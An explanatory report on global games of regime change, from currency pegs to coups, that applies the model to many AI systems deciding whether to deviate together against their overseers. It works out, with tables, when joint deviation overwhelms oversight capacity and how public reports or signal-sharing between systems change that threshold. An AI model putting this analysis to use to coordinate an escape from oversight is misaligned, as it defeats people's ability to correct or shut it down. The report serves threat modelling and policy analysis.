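# Global games of regime change and coordinated deviation by AI systems

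## Coordinated attacks and the question about AI oversight

Global games of regime change are economic models in which many agents each decide whether to attack an existing arrangement, called the regime, which falls only if enough of them attack at the same time. The regime can be a fixed exchange rate, a bank, a country's ability to keep borrowing, or a government. Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme introduced the term "global game" in 1993 for coordination games in which each agent has only a private, slightly wrong estimate of the true state of affairs. *Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks* (Morris and Shin, 1998) applied the method to currency crises. *Dynamic Global Games of Regime Change* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2007) set out the simple version described here, and *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (Baker, Eltokhy and Guo, 2026) adapted it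 to estimate what drives coups d'état.

AI safety researchers have described a problem with a similar structure. An AI system acting alone against its overseers would probably fail, because the overseers, or other AI systems working for them, would notice and stop it. Many systems acting at once might succeed, so whether any one system has reason to try depends on what it expects the others to do.

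### A currency peg that falls only if enough people sell

A central bank that fixes its exchange rate promises to buy its own currency at the fixed price from anyone who wants to sell, using its reserves of foreign money. If few people sell, the reserves last and the rate holds. If many sell, defending the rate costs the government more than the rate is worth to it, so it lets the currency fall. Speculators who borrowed the currency and sold it at the old price can then buy it back for less and keep the difference. If the rate holds, they lose what they spent on the trade.

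Britain went through this in September 1992, when sterling belonged to the European Exchange Rate Mechanism (ERM), which kept member currencies close to agreed rates. MoneyWeek's *16 September 1992* describes how traders sold pounds faster than the Bank of England could buy them. The authorities announced interest-rate rises from 10% to 12% and then to 15%, and at 7.40 that evening Britain suspended its membership. It used $22 billion of reserves to defend the pound, according to *Britain's Last Currency Crisis*, although the net loss was only about $4.91 billion. A few days later the French franc came under almost the same pressure, but France spent similar amounts and kept its rate, according to the Economic History Society's *A small remark with big consequences*.

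*Dynamic Speculative Attacks* (Chamley, 2002) compares a fixed exchange rate to a stag hunt, a game in which hunters can bring down a stag together but not alone. The speculators' combined reserves are much larger than the central bank's, but no ordinary speculator has enough to break the rate alone. An uprising against a dictator has the same form, because the police can arrest a few hundred demonstrators but not half the capital.

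Angeletos and colleagues reduce all of this to two options and two outcomes. There are very many agents, each too small to affect the result, and they all choose at the same moment. Write A for the share of agents who attack and θ (theta) for the strength of the regime, which is the smallest share whose attack brings it down. The regime falls if A is at least θ and survives otherwise. Each agent's payoff depends on its own choice and on the fate of the regime:

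| | Regime falls (A ≥ θ) | Regime survives (A < θ) |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 1 − c | −c |
| Abstain | 0 | 0 |

The cost of attacking, c, lies between 0 and 1. An agent that thinks an attack will succeed with probability p expects a payoff of p(1 − c) − (1 − p)c = p − c, so attacking is worthwhile only if p is at least c. The agent needs a 25% chance of success when c is 0.25 and a 90% chance when c is 0.9.

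The number c combines a prize and a penalty. Baker and colleagues treat these separately in their model of coups, where a participant gains b if the coup succeeds and loses k if it fails. Dividing both by b + k gives the payoffs in the table, with c = k/(b + k). If a plotter would lose three times as much from a failed coup as they would gain from a successful one, c is 0.75. A government can therefore raise c by punishing failed plotters more harshly or by leaving less for successful ones to gain.

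### Three ranges of strength, and two outcomes in the middle one

Since A is a share, it cannot drop below 0 or rise above 1, and this divides the possible values of θ into three ranges:

- **θ at or below 0:** the regime falls even if nobody attacks. Agents who know this all attack, because attacking pays 1 − c for certain.
- **θ above 0 and up to 1:** the regime falls if enough agents attack and survives if too few do.
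- **θ above 1:** the regime survives even if everybody attacks. Agents who know this all abstain.

Morris and Shin similarly divide the condition of a currency into "unstable", "ripe for attack" and "stable", although their "stable" differs from the top range here. Speculators could still force down a currency that Morris and Shin call stable, but it would then fall too little for the profit to cover the cost of the trade.

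The difficulty lies in the middle range. Suppose for now that θ = 0.4 and c = 0.25, and that everyone knows both numbers. If all the agents attack, the regime falls and each of them gets 0.75. An agent who backed out would get 0, and the regime would still fall. If nobody attacks, everyone gets 0, and a lone attacker would lose 0.25. In both cases, no agent can do better by changing only its own choice, which makes each outcome a Nash equilibrium. A partial attack is not an equilibrium. If 30% attack, the regime survives and each attacker would have done better to abstain. If 50% attack, the regime falls and each agent who abstained would have done better to join. The game therefore has two equilibria for the same values of θ and c, which economists call multiplicity.

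Both equilibria depend on strategic complementarity, which means that attacking becomes more attractive as more others attack. For example, an agent who does not know θ might consider every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. If this agent expects a share A to attack, the probability that θ is no greater than A is A. The expected payoff from attacking is then A − c, which rises with A.

The quiet equilibrium can hold even if no agent likes the regime. In the example, every agent would be better off if all attacked than if none did, but they may all still refrain because each expects the others to. An observer who sees no attack therefore learns little about what the agents want.

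### What common knowledge adds

The example assumed that θ is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Mutual knowledge is weaker and requires only that each agent know θ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* illustrates it with a class in which every student arrives knowing that the instructor will be late, but may believe that nobody else has heard. If the instructor had told the whole class together the day before, each student would also know that the others knew, and that the others knew that everyone knew. According to the encyclopedia, David Lewis gave the first full philosophical analysis of common knowledge in a 1969 book on convention.

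A speculator who knows that the central bank is weak, but suspects that other traders think it is strong, has good financial reason not to sell. Morris and Shin point out that traders may also start an attack even though each of them knows that the economy is sound, because each is unsure what the others believe.

Under common knowledge, the model has two equilibria throughout the middle range, including at θ = 0.05 and θ = 0.95, whatever the value of c. Morris and Shin give two reasons why economists should want a model that singles out one outcome. First, multiple equilibria do not explain the timing of attacks. By most accounts, they write, the ERM had been ripe for attack for at least two years before the crisis of the early 1990s, and the Mexican peso for perhaps a year before its own. Concerted selling would have worked at any point in those periods, so self-fulfilling beliefs alone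 cannot explain why the attacks came when they did. Second, some economists had proposed making currency trades more expensive to discourage attacks, and a model that does not explain speculators' beliefs cannot show whether this would work.

Britain and France faced the same attack in 1992 and spent similar amounts, with opposite results, but the evidence doesn't establish that these outcomes were two equilibria at the same θ. The Economic History Society attributes France's escape partly to a difference between the two countries, so France may have had the higher θ. Nobody observes θ directly outside a laboratory, which makes it hard to tell whether a regime survived because it was strong or because too few people attacked.

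### Many AI systems under one set of overseers

We can treat AI systems as the agents and human oversight as the regime, where developers and operators monitor the systems, correct them and, if necessary, shut them down. We assume that each system would gain from escaping this oversight. A system deviates when it acts against its overseers' instructions. The overseers detect and stop the deviating systems if there are only a few, but they cannot cope if enough deviate at once, and no system knows how many that would take.

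The alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2023), in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, describes a future in which AI systems run much of the economy and do most of the monitoring of one another, so the rest oppose any system that misbehaves alone. Once the systems could take control by acting together, it is reasonable for each to try if and only if the others will too. As in a human revolt or coup, there are then two equilibria, one in which no system tries and one in which they all do. A shock such as a war, a cascade of early failures, or signals between the systems could move the world from the first to the second. In an earlier essay, *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano called such an event a "correlated automation failure". He expected an unrecoverable one to come during a conflict between states, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, because that would be the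 first moment at which people could not recover.

The terms of the model carry over as follows:

| In the model | Currency peg | Oversight of AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking share, A | Share of speculators who sell | Share of AI systems that deviate at the same time |
| Strength, θ | Smallest share whose selling forces a devaluation | The overseers' response capacity: the smallest share whose deviation they cannot contain |
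| Cost of attacking, c | Cost of a failed trade, relative to the possible gain | What a caught system loses (through retraining or shutdown, for example), relative to the possible gain |
| Private signal, x | A speculator's own estimate of the peg's strength | A system's own estimate of the overseers' capacity |

This mapping is a hypothesis about systems that have such goals, not evidence that any system has them. Christiano suggests two ways such goals might arise. A system trained to obtain high reward might learn that the surest way to get it is to take control of how people measure its results. Or training might leave a system with some unrelated aim, and the system might perform well in training so that its developers do not change it. He thought both were plausible, and in the talk he put the probability of his conclusions at "tens of percent" rather than calling them very likely.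 In the 2019 essay he said he did not know how often training would produce policies that seek influence for themselves. Even for systems with such goals, some of the model's assumptions, such as identical payoffs for every agent, may not hold.

AI systems could also fail together without taking account of one another. If developers train many systems in the same way, the systems may share a flaw that one event could trigger in all of them. In part of the cascade described in *What failure looks like*, for example, a few automated systems go wrong after a local shock, and the growing disturbance pushes more systems into conditions their training did not prepare them for. A game of regime change does not describe this process, because it applies to systems whose choices depend on what they expect the others to choose.

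A hypothetical company runs 1,000 AI agents, and its security staff can isolate at most 199 at once, so θ is 0.2. If an agent would lose as much from capture as it would gain from escape, c is 0.5, and deviating is worthwhile only if the agent sees at least a 50% chance that 200 or more agents will deviate. If better tools let the staff contain all 1,000 agents at once, θ is above 1 and deviation is pointless however well the agents coordinate. If monitoring has already broken down, θ is at or below 0 and an agent can escape by itself. In February 2023, Christiano judged that people would probably be all right even if every deep learning system turned against them at once, which corresponds to θ above 1 at that time. He expected a joint takeover to become more feasible as AI systems grew more capable and people handed more of the economy to them.

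He also argued that the peaceful equilibrium becomes less stable the more easily the systems could win, because fewer defectors would then be enough to show the others that defection was likely to succeed. This is a reasonable guess, but the game with common knowledge doesn't support it, since both equilibria exist there at θ = 0.2 and at θ = 0.8, whether the penalty is mild or severe. Overseers who want to know whether extra response capacity would make a joint deviation less likely need a model in which the outcome depends on capacity. Morris and Shin obtained one by replacing common knowledge of θ with slightly inaccurate private signals, which produces a single critical strength.

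## How private signals produce a single threshold

*Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (Carlsson and van Damme, 1993) showed that games with two players and two actions no longer have multiple equilibria if each player sees the payoffs with its own small error. Morris and Shin extended the result to many speculators. The two-player version comes first here because it is easier to follow.

### Two systems that each see the cost slightly wrong

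Suppose two AI systems can escape oversight only by deviating together. The payoffs are those of the regime game, but the systems are unsure about the cost c rather than the overseers' strength. Carlsson and van Damme's example involved two investors, but the payoffs are the same if we write the return on the investment as 1 − c.

If both systems knew c exactly, each would abstain whenever c was above 1 and deviate whenever c was below 0, because even a failed attempt would then be better than abstaining. For any c between 0 and 1, there would be two equilibria, one in which both deviate and one in which both abstain.

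Suppose each system has a private estimate of c with a small random error. A system whose estimate is well above 1 abstains. A system whose estimate is just below 1 needs to be almost certain that the other will deviate before it does so itself. But the other's estimate is about as likely to be higher than its own as lower, so there is a nearly even chance that the other will abstain, and this system abstains too. A system with a slightly lower estimate can work this out and abstains for the same reason. The argument continues downwards until the estimate reaches 1/2, where an even chance that the other will deviate is enough. A similar argument runs upwards from 0. A system whose estimate is just above 0 needs only a small chance that the other will deviate and has about an even one, so it deviates. The two arguments meet at 1/2, so a system deviates if its estimate is below 1/2 and abstains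 if it is above.

Each system therefore deviates if it estimates c at less than 1/2 and abstains if it estimates c at more. If the true cost is 0.6 and the errors are tiny, each system knows that they would each gain 0.4 by deviating together, but neither deviates. In their survey *Global Games*, Morris and Shin (2000) stress that this holds however small the errors are. It is enough that, at some possible costs, a player would act the same way whatever the other did.

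John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten had already proposed a criterion, risk dominance, that picks out the same outcome. In a symmetric game with two players and two actions, the risk-dominant action is the better choice for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to take either action. Carlsson and van Damme proved that, as the errors vanish, players in two-by-two games who eliminate dominated strategies must reach the risk-dominant equilibrium. This may not be the equilibrium both players prefer. At c = 0.6, both would be better off if both deviated, but neither can rely on the other to do so.

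### Many systems and the overseers' capacity

In Morris and Shin's currency model, each speculator receives an estimate of the state of the economy that can be wrong by at most a small amount. Even these bounded errors prevent the state from being common knowledge.

Suppose each AI system's estimate of θ, the overseers' capacity, can be wrong by at most 0.1. A system that estimates θ at 0.35 knows that θ is at least 0.25, so it knows that the overseers can stop a lone deviator. Other systems' estimates can differ from its own by up to 0.2, so they are all at least 0.15, and it therefore knows that every system knows θ is above 0. But a system with an estimate of 0.15 would have to allow for others with estimates of −0.05, and those would think oversight might already have collapsed. So the system at 0.35 cannot be sure that every system knows that every system knows θ is above 0. Each further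 level of knowledge requires an estimate higher by another 0.2, so no estimate is high enough for every level.

Morris and Shin proved that every equilibrium of the game with these errors has the same critical state. The government gives up the peg at or below it and defends the peg above it.

The derivation is simplest with normally distributed errors. Each agent sees a signal x = θ + error, where the errors are independent with mean zero and precision β, so their standard deviation is 1/√β. The agents have a flat prior, meaning they consider every value of θ equally likely before seeing their signals. After seeing x, an agent believes θ is normally distributed around x with the same standard deviation as the errors. A flat prior over all numbers is not a proper probability distribution, because its total is infinite, but the resulting beliefs are well defined. Morris and Shin's survey shows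 that any smooth prior gives nearly the same answer once the private errors are small enough.

Suppose c is 0.6 and the error has a standard deviation of 0.1, so √β = 10. An agent attacks if it estimates the chance of success to be at least 60%. We can work out what it will do without assuming that it knows the others' strategies.

Attacking is least attractive when nobody else attacks, because the regime then falls only if θ is at or below 0. An agent with a signal of about −0.03 or lower thinks this at least 60% likely, so it attacks whatever it expects of the others. If everybody else attacks, the regime survives only if θ is above 1. An agent with a signal above about 0.97 thinks survival likely enough to abstain even then.

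In the next round, each agent takes into account what the others have just worked out. Agents with signals of −0.03 or lower will certainly attack. When θ is 0.10, slightly more than 10% of agents receive such signals, so the regime falls even if nobody else joins them. That makes attacking safe for agents with signals of up to about 0.08. At the top, agents with signals above 0.97 will certainly abstain, so a regime with a strength of 0.87 survives even if all the rest attack, and agents with signals above 0.84 abstain as well. Further rounds extend both ranges:

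| Round of reasoning | Agents attack at signals up to | Agents abstain at signals above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.03 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Limit | 0.375 | 0.375 |

The only strategy that survives is to attack if and only if the signal is at or below x* ≈ 0.375. The procedure works because of strategic complementarity, which means that the worst case for an attacker is always that as few others as possible attack.

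Elimination also rules out coordination on sunspots, which are events that all agents observe but that have no bearing on the regime's strength, such as a particular date. When common knowledge leaves two equilibria, agents can use a sunspot to choose between them. *Speculative Attacks* (Heinemann and Illing, 2000) extended Morris and Shin's result to a broader class of error distributions and showed that the equilibrium remains unique when sunspots are possible. If the assumptions hold for AI systems, a sunspot could not trigger a joint deviation.

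### Two equations for the critical strength

The limit can also be calculated directly. If every agent attacks at signals up to x*, the attacking share is the share of agents whose signals are that low. At strength θ this is Φ(√β(x* − θ)), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most z. The share falls as θ rises, so there is exactly one strength at which it is just large enough to bring the regime down:

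θ* = Φ(√β(x* − θ*))

The regime falls if θ is at or below θ* and survives if θ is above it.

An agent whose signal is exactly x* must be indifferent between attacking and abstaining, which means that it puts the probability of success at c:

Pr(θ ≤ θ* | x*) = Φ(√β(θ* − x*)) = c

The expressions inside the two Φs are the same except for their sign, and Φ(−z) = 1 − Φ(z). The right-hand side of the first equation is therefore 1 − c, and we get

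θ* = 1 − c

The signal cutoff is then x* = θ* + Φ⁻¹(θ*)/√β, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. In the example, θ* is 0.40 and Φ⁻¹(0.40) is about −0.253, so x* is 0.40 − 0.0253, or about 0.375. *Defense Feedback and Global-Game Selection* (Lukyanov and Yosifov, 2026) obtains the same critical strength as a benchmark for a more complicated model of currency attacks.

The other agents must also want to follow the rule. An agent with a signal of 0.30 puts the probability that θ is below 0.40 at 84%, which is more than it needs to attack, and an agent with a signal of 0.50 puts it at 16%. The probability falls as the signal rises, so agents with signals below the cutoff prefer to attack and those with signals above it prefer to abstain.

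More accurate signals (a higher precision β) bring the cutoff x* closer to the critical strength θ*, which stays at 1 − c whatever the value of β.

### Why every attacking share looks equally likely

The agent at the cutoff learns something about θ from its signal, but not how that signal ranks among the others. If there are 100 other agents, the number with lower signals is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 100. Agents with lower signals attack, so from this agent's point of view, the attacking share A is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

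For any share z between 0 and 1, the attacking share is at most z when θ is at least x* − Φ⁻¹(z)/√β. An agent with signal x* assigns probability z to this, whatever the value of β, so the agent's belief about the attacking share is uniform between 0 and 1.

An attack on a regime of strength θ* succeeds if A is at least θ*, which has probability 1 − θ* under a uniform belief. The agent at the cutoff is indifferent if this probability equals c, so the critical strength is θ* = 1 − c.

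This also explains why the second equilibrium does not return when the errors become very small. An agent whose error is 0.001 knows the strength of the regime almost exactly, but it has no better idea of its own rank than an agent whose error is 0.1. The uncertainty about rank disappears only if the error is exactly zero. (A public report would change this, because an agent could compare its own signal with the report and guess whether the others were likely to be more or less pessimistic.)

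The survey calls beliefs of this kind "Laplacian", after Pierre-Simon Laplace's suggestion that someone with no information should treat all possibilities as equally likely. An agent who can't carry out ten rounds of elimination can instead estimate θ from the signal, suppose that every attacking share is equally likely, and choose the better action. In the running example, this shortcut gives a signal cutoff of 0.40, compared with the exact 0.375, and the gap closes as the errors shrink. An agent could therefore behave roughly as the theory predicts without reasoning about other agents' reasoning. Laboratory experiments can test whether people do use cutoffs.

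The uniform belief is the many-player counterpart of the even chance in risk dominance, although the two can favour different actions at the same cost. Suppose again that c is 0.6. Two systems that can only succeed together abstain, because a 50% chance that the other attacks is less than the 60% needed. In a large population with θ = 0.3, a system with the uniform belief would see a 70% chance that at least 30% of the others attack, so attacking is the better choice. The results differ because an attack on a weak regime can succeed without most of the population, while each of the two systems needs the other.

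### A small loss of capacity

Return to the company with 1,000 AI agents, and suppose that c is now 0.6 for each of them and that their estimates of the overseers' capacity have a standard error of 0.1. They all use the cutoff of 0.375. Only the overseers' capacity differs between the rows of this table:

| Overseers' capacity, θ | Deviations needed | Deviations expected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
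| 0.50 | 500 | 105 | Oversight holds |
| 0.41 | 410 | 362 | Oversight holds |
| 0.39 | 390 | 439 | Oversight fails |
| 0.30 | 300 | 772 | Oversight fails |

At θ = 0.5, about 10.5% of the agents deviate because they happen to underestimate the overseers, and the overseers contain them. At θ = 0.3, about 77% deviate and oversight fails. Oversight holds at 0.41 but fails at 0.39, where the staff can handle 20 fewer agents. The agents' goals, payoffs and decision rule are the same in every row. An observer who saw oversight hold one month and collapse the next might conclude that the agents had become more hostile, when only the overseers' capacity had changed.

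With a standard error of 0.1, the number of deviations rises fairly smoothly as capacity falls, and only the outcome changes abruptly. With a standard error of 0.01, the number of deviations also changes abruptly, from 105 at θ = 0.41 to 772 at θ = 0.39. Fewer failed attempts would then precede a successful one.

With private signals, extra capacity protects the overseers if it lifts θ above 1 − c, even if they could not contain every agent at once. With c = 0.6, oversight survives at every capacity above 0.40, although all the agents acting together could bring it down at any capacity up to 1.

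Raising the penalty for a failed attempt also helps, which answers Morris and Shin's question about more expensive currency trades. If c rises from 0.6 to 0.7, the critical strength drops from 0.40 to 0.30. At θ = 0.35, the expected share of deviating agents falls from about 60% to about 15%, so oversight holds instead of failing.

Payoffs can have less obvious effects by moving the threshold. Morris and Shin's survey describes creditors who must decide whether to keep lending to a project. A creditor who leaves receives collateral worth κ, while one who stays receives 1 if the project succeeds and nothing if it fails. Leaving corresponds to attacking, with c = 1 − κ, so in the simplest version the project collapses if its strength is at or below κ. Better collateral protects creditors in a collapse, but it also makes them more willing to leave, which makes a collapse more likely. When κ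 is small, the second effect is larger, so better collateral lowers the value of the debt.

The analysis so far assumes that the agents cannot share their signals. The survey also considers two players who can tell each other their signals before choosing whether to attack. If each player gains from the other's attack only when it attacks too, there is an equilibrium in which they report honestly and attack together whenever that is worthwhile for both. If each would gain from the other's attack even while abstaining, each has a reason to exaggerate the prospects of success, and their reports are no longer fully honest. A group of AI systems that could communicate and trusted one another might therefore overcome regimes well above the critical strength.

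### An error in the 1998 paper

The uniform belief is easy to get wrong, and Morris and Shin did so in their first paper. Their theorem that there is a single critical state was correct, but a second theorem gave the wrong formula for it when the errors are very small. They reasoned that a speculator at the cutoff would think the peg equally likely to fall or to survive. In fact, this speculator thinks every attacking share equally likely, so the chance that the peg falls depends on how large a share is needed. If it takes 80% of speculators, for instance, the chance is 20%. Frank Heinemann pointed out the mistake in 2000, and the survey gives the corrected condition:

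(1 − a(θ)) × (fall in the exchange rate) = cost of the trade

Here a(θ) is the share of speculators who must sell to force a devaluation. If we set a(θ) = θ and use this report's payoff scale, the condition becomes 1 − θ = c.

The correction matters for policy. The original formula omitted the share a(θ), and Morris and Shin concluded from it that the amount of money available to speculators would make no difference when speculators were well informed. The corrected condition includes a(θ), so a central bank with larger reserves has a lower critical state and is less likely to lose its peg. According to the survey, in the limit of very small errors, the extra reserves work entirely by changing what speculators expect of one another and do not stop any attack that actually takes place.

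The same mistake in the AI example would suggest that agents deviate whenever c is below 1/2, no matter how well prepared the overseers are.

### Does one kind of uncertainty produce the result?

The derivation depends on how the agents' uncertainty is modeled. In *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements*, Weinstein and Yildiz (2007) argue that other models of this uncertainty, just as close to common knowledge, can lead to any outcome that was possible in the original game. One of their examples builds on Ariel Rubinstein's 1989 e-mail game.

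Suppose the two systems from earlier, which can only escape together, face a c of either 0.6 or 1.4, with equal probability, and system 1 learns which. If c is 0.6, system 1 automatically sends a message to system 2, which automatically replies, and so on. Each message has a 50% chance of getting lost, and the exchange stops when one is. After a long exchange, each system knows that c is 0.6, knows that the other knows it, and so on through many levels.

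Nevertheless, neither system ever deviates. If c is 1.4, system 1 abstains. If system 2 receives nothing, it puts the probability that c is 1.4 at two thirds, so it abstains as well. If system 1 has sent a message and received no reply, it puts the probability that its message was lost at two thirds, in which case system 2 abstains. That leaves at most a one-third chance that system 2 deviates, which is less than the 60% system 1 needs. The same reasoning applies after any number of messages.

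If the cost of 1.4 were −0.2 instead, system 1 would deviate at that cost even alone. Each step would then give a two-thirds chance that the other system will deviate, which is more than the required 60%, so both systems would deviate after any number of messages. After exchanging 50 messages, the systems would have almost the same beliefs in both versions, but they would deviate only in the version with −0.2.

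Weinstein and Yildiz generalise this to all games with finitely many players and actions. They assume that every action would be the best choice under some conceivable payoffs, regardless of what others do. Then, in a model with finitely many types of player, a tiny change in beliefs can make any action that survives elimination the only one that survives. They agree with Carlsson and van Damme that multiplicity is a borderline case, which almost any small change in beliefs would remove. But an analyst who can observe only a few levels of the agents' beliefs cannot tell which outcome will remain.

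Frankel, Morris and Pauzner, in *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities*, proved that a single outcome survives with any number of players and actions, but that this outcome may depend on the shape of the noise in the private signals. Morris and Shin's survey shows that the outcome doesn't depend on the shape of the noise in the two-action game with identical payoffs used here.

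The defenders' main reply is that the uniqueness result comes from players' rank beliefs. A player's rank belief is the probability it gives to its own payoff parameter being higher than its opponent's. *Common belief foundations of global games* (Morris, Shin and Yildiz, 2016), which one of the critics co-wrote, shows that a single action survives whenever the players are nearly certain of these beliefs, nearly certain that the others are, and so on. Small private errors produce this condition, with each player giving itself an even chance of ranking higher or lower, but other sources of uncertainty could produce it too.

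In the e-mail game, by contrast, each system thinks it twice as likely that the other has seen fewer messages than that it has seen more, because messages are lost so often. If messages were lost less than a third of the time, the chance that the other system also deviates in the second version would fall below 60%, and the argument would no longer show that the systems must deviate. In the first version, they would still abstain at any rate of loss. As the chances become more even, only the argument for the risk-dominant action still holds.

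Weinstein and Yildiz also limit the objection to situations with no earlier stage at which everyone knew how the signals would arise. If there was such a stage and the original payoffs were very likely from the start, Atsushi Kajii and Stephen Morris's approach allows only the risk-dominant outcome in an example like this. Penta (2013), in *On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty*, adds that Weinstein and Yildiz's assumption about conceivable payoffs amounts to dropping all common knowledge of payoffs, which is often an unnecessarily demanding test.

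For AI systems, the dispute depends on how they form their estimates and what they believe about one another's. If each system tests the overseers separately and knows that the others do the same, an even belief about rank is reasonable, and so is the formula θ* = 1 − c. But the threshold is sensitive to fairly small departures from these conditions. Suppose that each of the 1,000 agents wrongly believes that the others' estimates of the overseers' capacity run 0.05 too low, which is half the standard error, and that they all know they think this way about one another. Each then expects more agents to deviate than the facts justify. The cutoff for the signal rises from 0.375 to about 0.57, and the critical strength from 0.40 to about 0.56. Overseers who could contain just under half of the agents would be safe in the original example but would lose control in this one.

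## Public reports, shared errors and large players

The single threshold depends on the agent at the cutoff not knowing how its estimate ranks among the others. If all the agents see the same report, that agent can compare its estimate with the report, and a sufficiently accurate report restores the multiple equilibria of the game with common knowledge.

### How accurate the report has to be

Suppose an auditor publishes an estimate z of the overseers' capacity θ. The error in z is normally distributed with precision α and independent of the agents' private errors, which have precision β. Everyone sees z and knows that everyone sees it. An agent with private signal x now believes that θ is normally distributed with mean (βx + αz)/(α + β) and precision α + β.

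The regime still falls at strengths up to θ* = Φ(√β(x* − θ*)), but the agent at the cutoff is now indifferent when

Φ(√(α + β) × (θ* − (βx* + αz)/(α + β))) = c

Solving the first equation for x* and substituting the result into the second gives a single equation for the critical strength:

Φ⁻¹(θ*) − (α/√β)(θ* − z) = √(1 + α/β) × Φ⁻¹(1 − c)

Angeletos and Werning (2006) derive this equation for the same payoffs in *Crises and Prices* and credit the result that follows from it to Morris and Shin. Without a report, α is 0 and the equation reduces to θ* = 1 − c.

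The number of solutions depends on how the left-hand side changes as θ* goes from 0 to 1. The first term, Φ⁻¹(θ*), always rises. Its slope is lowest at θ* = 1/2, where it equals √(2π), or about 2.51. The second term pulls the left-hand side down with a constant slope of α/√β. If α/√β is at most √(2π), the left-hand side rises all the way and there is one solution for every possible report. If α/√β is larger, the left-hand side falls over a middle range, and some reports then have three solutions. The critical strength is therefore unique at every public signal if and only if

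α ≤ √(2πβ)

In the running example, the private signals have a standard error of 0.1, so β is 100 and the limit on α is about 25, which corresponds to a public report with a standard error of about 0.20. A more accurate report can restore multiple equilibria.

The public report can still have this effect when it is much less accurate than the private signals. If the private standard error falls to 0.01, the limit for the public report's standard error is 0.063, about six times as large. If the private standard error falls to 0.001, the limit is 0.020, twenty times as large.

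The same condition applies to a belief that the agents share from the start, because a common prior with mean z and precision α affects their calculations exactly as a public report does. Lukyanov and Yosifov use the equivalent condition on the prior in their model of currency attacks. AI systems that had all learned about their overseers from the same published documents might start with such a prior, if each also knew what the others had learned.

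### Three critical strengths from one report

Suppose the auditor reports a capacity of 0.5 with a standard error of 0.1, and c is 0.6 as before. The equation becomes Φ⁻¹(θ*) = 10θ* − 5.36, which has three solutions. The table shows what each would mean for the company with 1,000 agents if its true capacity is also 0.5, so that it takes 500 deviations to overwhelm the staff:

| Situation | Critical strength, θ* | Signal cutoff, x* | Deviations expected | Result |
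|---|---|---|---|---|
| No report | 0.40 | 0.375 | 105 | Oversight holds |
| Report, quiet equilibrium | Near 0 | −0.54 | 0 | Oversight holds |
| Report, middle equilibrium | 0.55 | 0.56 | 725 | Oversight fails |
| Report, aggressive equilibrium | Near 1 | 1.46 | 1,000 | Oversight fails |

In the quiet equilibrium, an agent at the cutoff has a private estimate of −0.54. Combining this with the public report of 0.5, the agent concludes that capacity, θ, is about −0.02 and that almost every other agent has a higher private estimate than its own. It therefore expects almost nobody else to deviate, in which case deviating can succeed only if θ is at or below 0. The agent puts the probability of that at 60%, which makes it indifferent between deviating and not deviating.

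In the aggressive equilibrium, by contrast, an agent with an estimate of 1.46 concludes that θ is about 0.98 and that almost all the others have lower estimates and will deviate. Deviation then succeeds as long as θ ≤ 1, which the agent again considers 60% likely. In both cases, the report makes the agent nearly certain of its rank, when it would otherwise consider every rank equally likely.

The middle equilibrium is unstable. If the agents expected a critical strength of 0.56 instead of 0.548, their best responses would produce 0.567, the best responses to that would produce 0.578, and so on up to the aggressive equilibrium. An expectation slightly below 0.548 would lead down to the quiet equilibrium.

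With these precisions, there are three equilibria only if the report lies between about 0.18 and 0.75. Below that range, the only equilibrium is an aggressive one, and above it, the only equilibrium is a quiet one.

Within the range, the model doesn't determine which equilibrium the agents play. A sunspot, such as a date they all notice, can matter again because it gives them a way to choose one.

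A report too inaccurate to restore multiplicity can still move the threshold a long way. If its standard error is 0.25, each agent gives it a weight of only 14% and its own signal the other 86%. The single critical strength is then 0.25 after a report of 0.5, 0.38 after a report of 0.4, and 0.55 after a report of 0.3. Lowering the report from 0.5 to 0.3 reduces each agent's estimate of θ by less than 0.03, but it more than doubles the critical strength. The agents respond mainly to the report's effect on one another. (Overseers who choose what to disclose also reveal something by their choice, which complicates the problem.)

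### Two routes to common knowledge

Hellwig (2000), in *Public information, private information and the multiplicity of equilibria in co-ordination games*, argued that Morris and Shin's result for very small errors depends on how one approaches common knowledge. Multiple equilibria can survive if the agents also have useful public information and all the errors shrink together.

In the journal version, *Public information, private information, and the multiplicity of equilibria in coordination games*, Hellwig (2002) proved that the set of equilibria approaches that of the game with common knowledge if the variance of the public signal shrinks faster than the standard error of the private ones. In the notation used here, α/√β must grow without limit. If the private standard error falls from 0.1 to 0.001 while the public standard error falls from 0.20 to 0.02, the ratio is unchanged, so the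 game stays at the boundary between one equilibrium and several.

Hellwig also explains this rate in terms of common p-belief. A fact is common p-belief if everyone thinks it has a probability of at least p, everyone thinks there is a probability of at least p that everyone thinks this, and so on. Common p-belief approaches common knowledge under the same condition on the two variances. When private signals are very accurate and public ones are poor, each agent knows θ almost exactly, but the agents' beliefs about one another's beliefs remain far from common knowledge.

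For AI systems, this means that whether there is a single threshold depends on how much of the information is public as well as on how well informed each system is.

### Prices that publicize private information

So far, the accuracy of the public report has not depended on the agents. In Angeletos and Werning's model, the agents produce the public information themselves by trading. Agents with private signals first trade an asset whose value depends on θ, then see its price and choose whether to attack. Random variation in the asset's supply keeps the price from revealing θ exactly.

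Agents with more accurate private signals trade more aggressively on them, so the price follows θ more closely. The price works like a public report with a standard error of kσ², where σ is the standard error of the private signals and k increases with the agents' risk aversion and the variation in supply. Halving σ therefore divides the error in the price by four. The smallest public error that keeps the equilibrium unique falls only by a factor of about 1.4, so sufficiently accurate private signals always lead to multiple equilibria.

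For example, suppose k is 30. When σ is 0.1, the price has a standard error of 0.30, which is above the limit of 0.20, so there is one equilibrium. When σ is 0.05, the standard error falls to 0.075, which is below the new limit of 0.14, so there are multiple equilibria. If an auditor's report with a fixed standard error of 0.30 replaced the price, the same improvement in private signals would keep the equilibrium unique, and by a wider margin.

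When the value of the asset depends on the size of the attack instead of on θ, several equilibrium prices can clear the market for the same θ and supply. A high price discourages attackers, and a smaller attack makes the asset worth more, so a higher price can increase demand.

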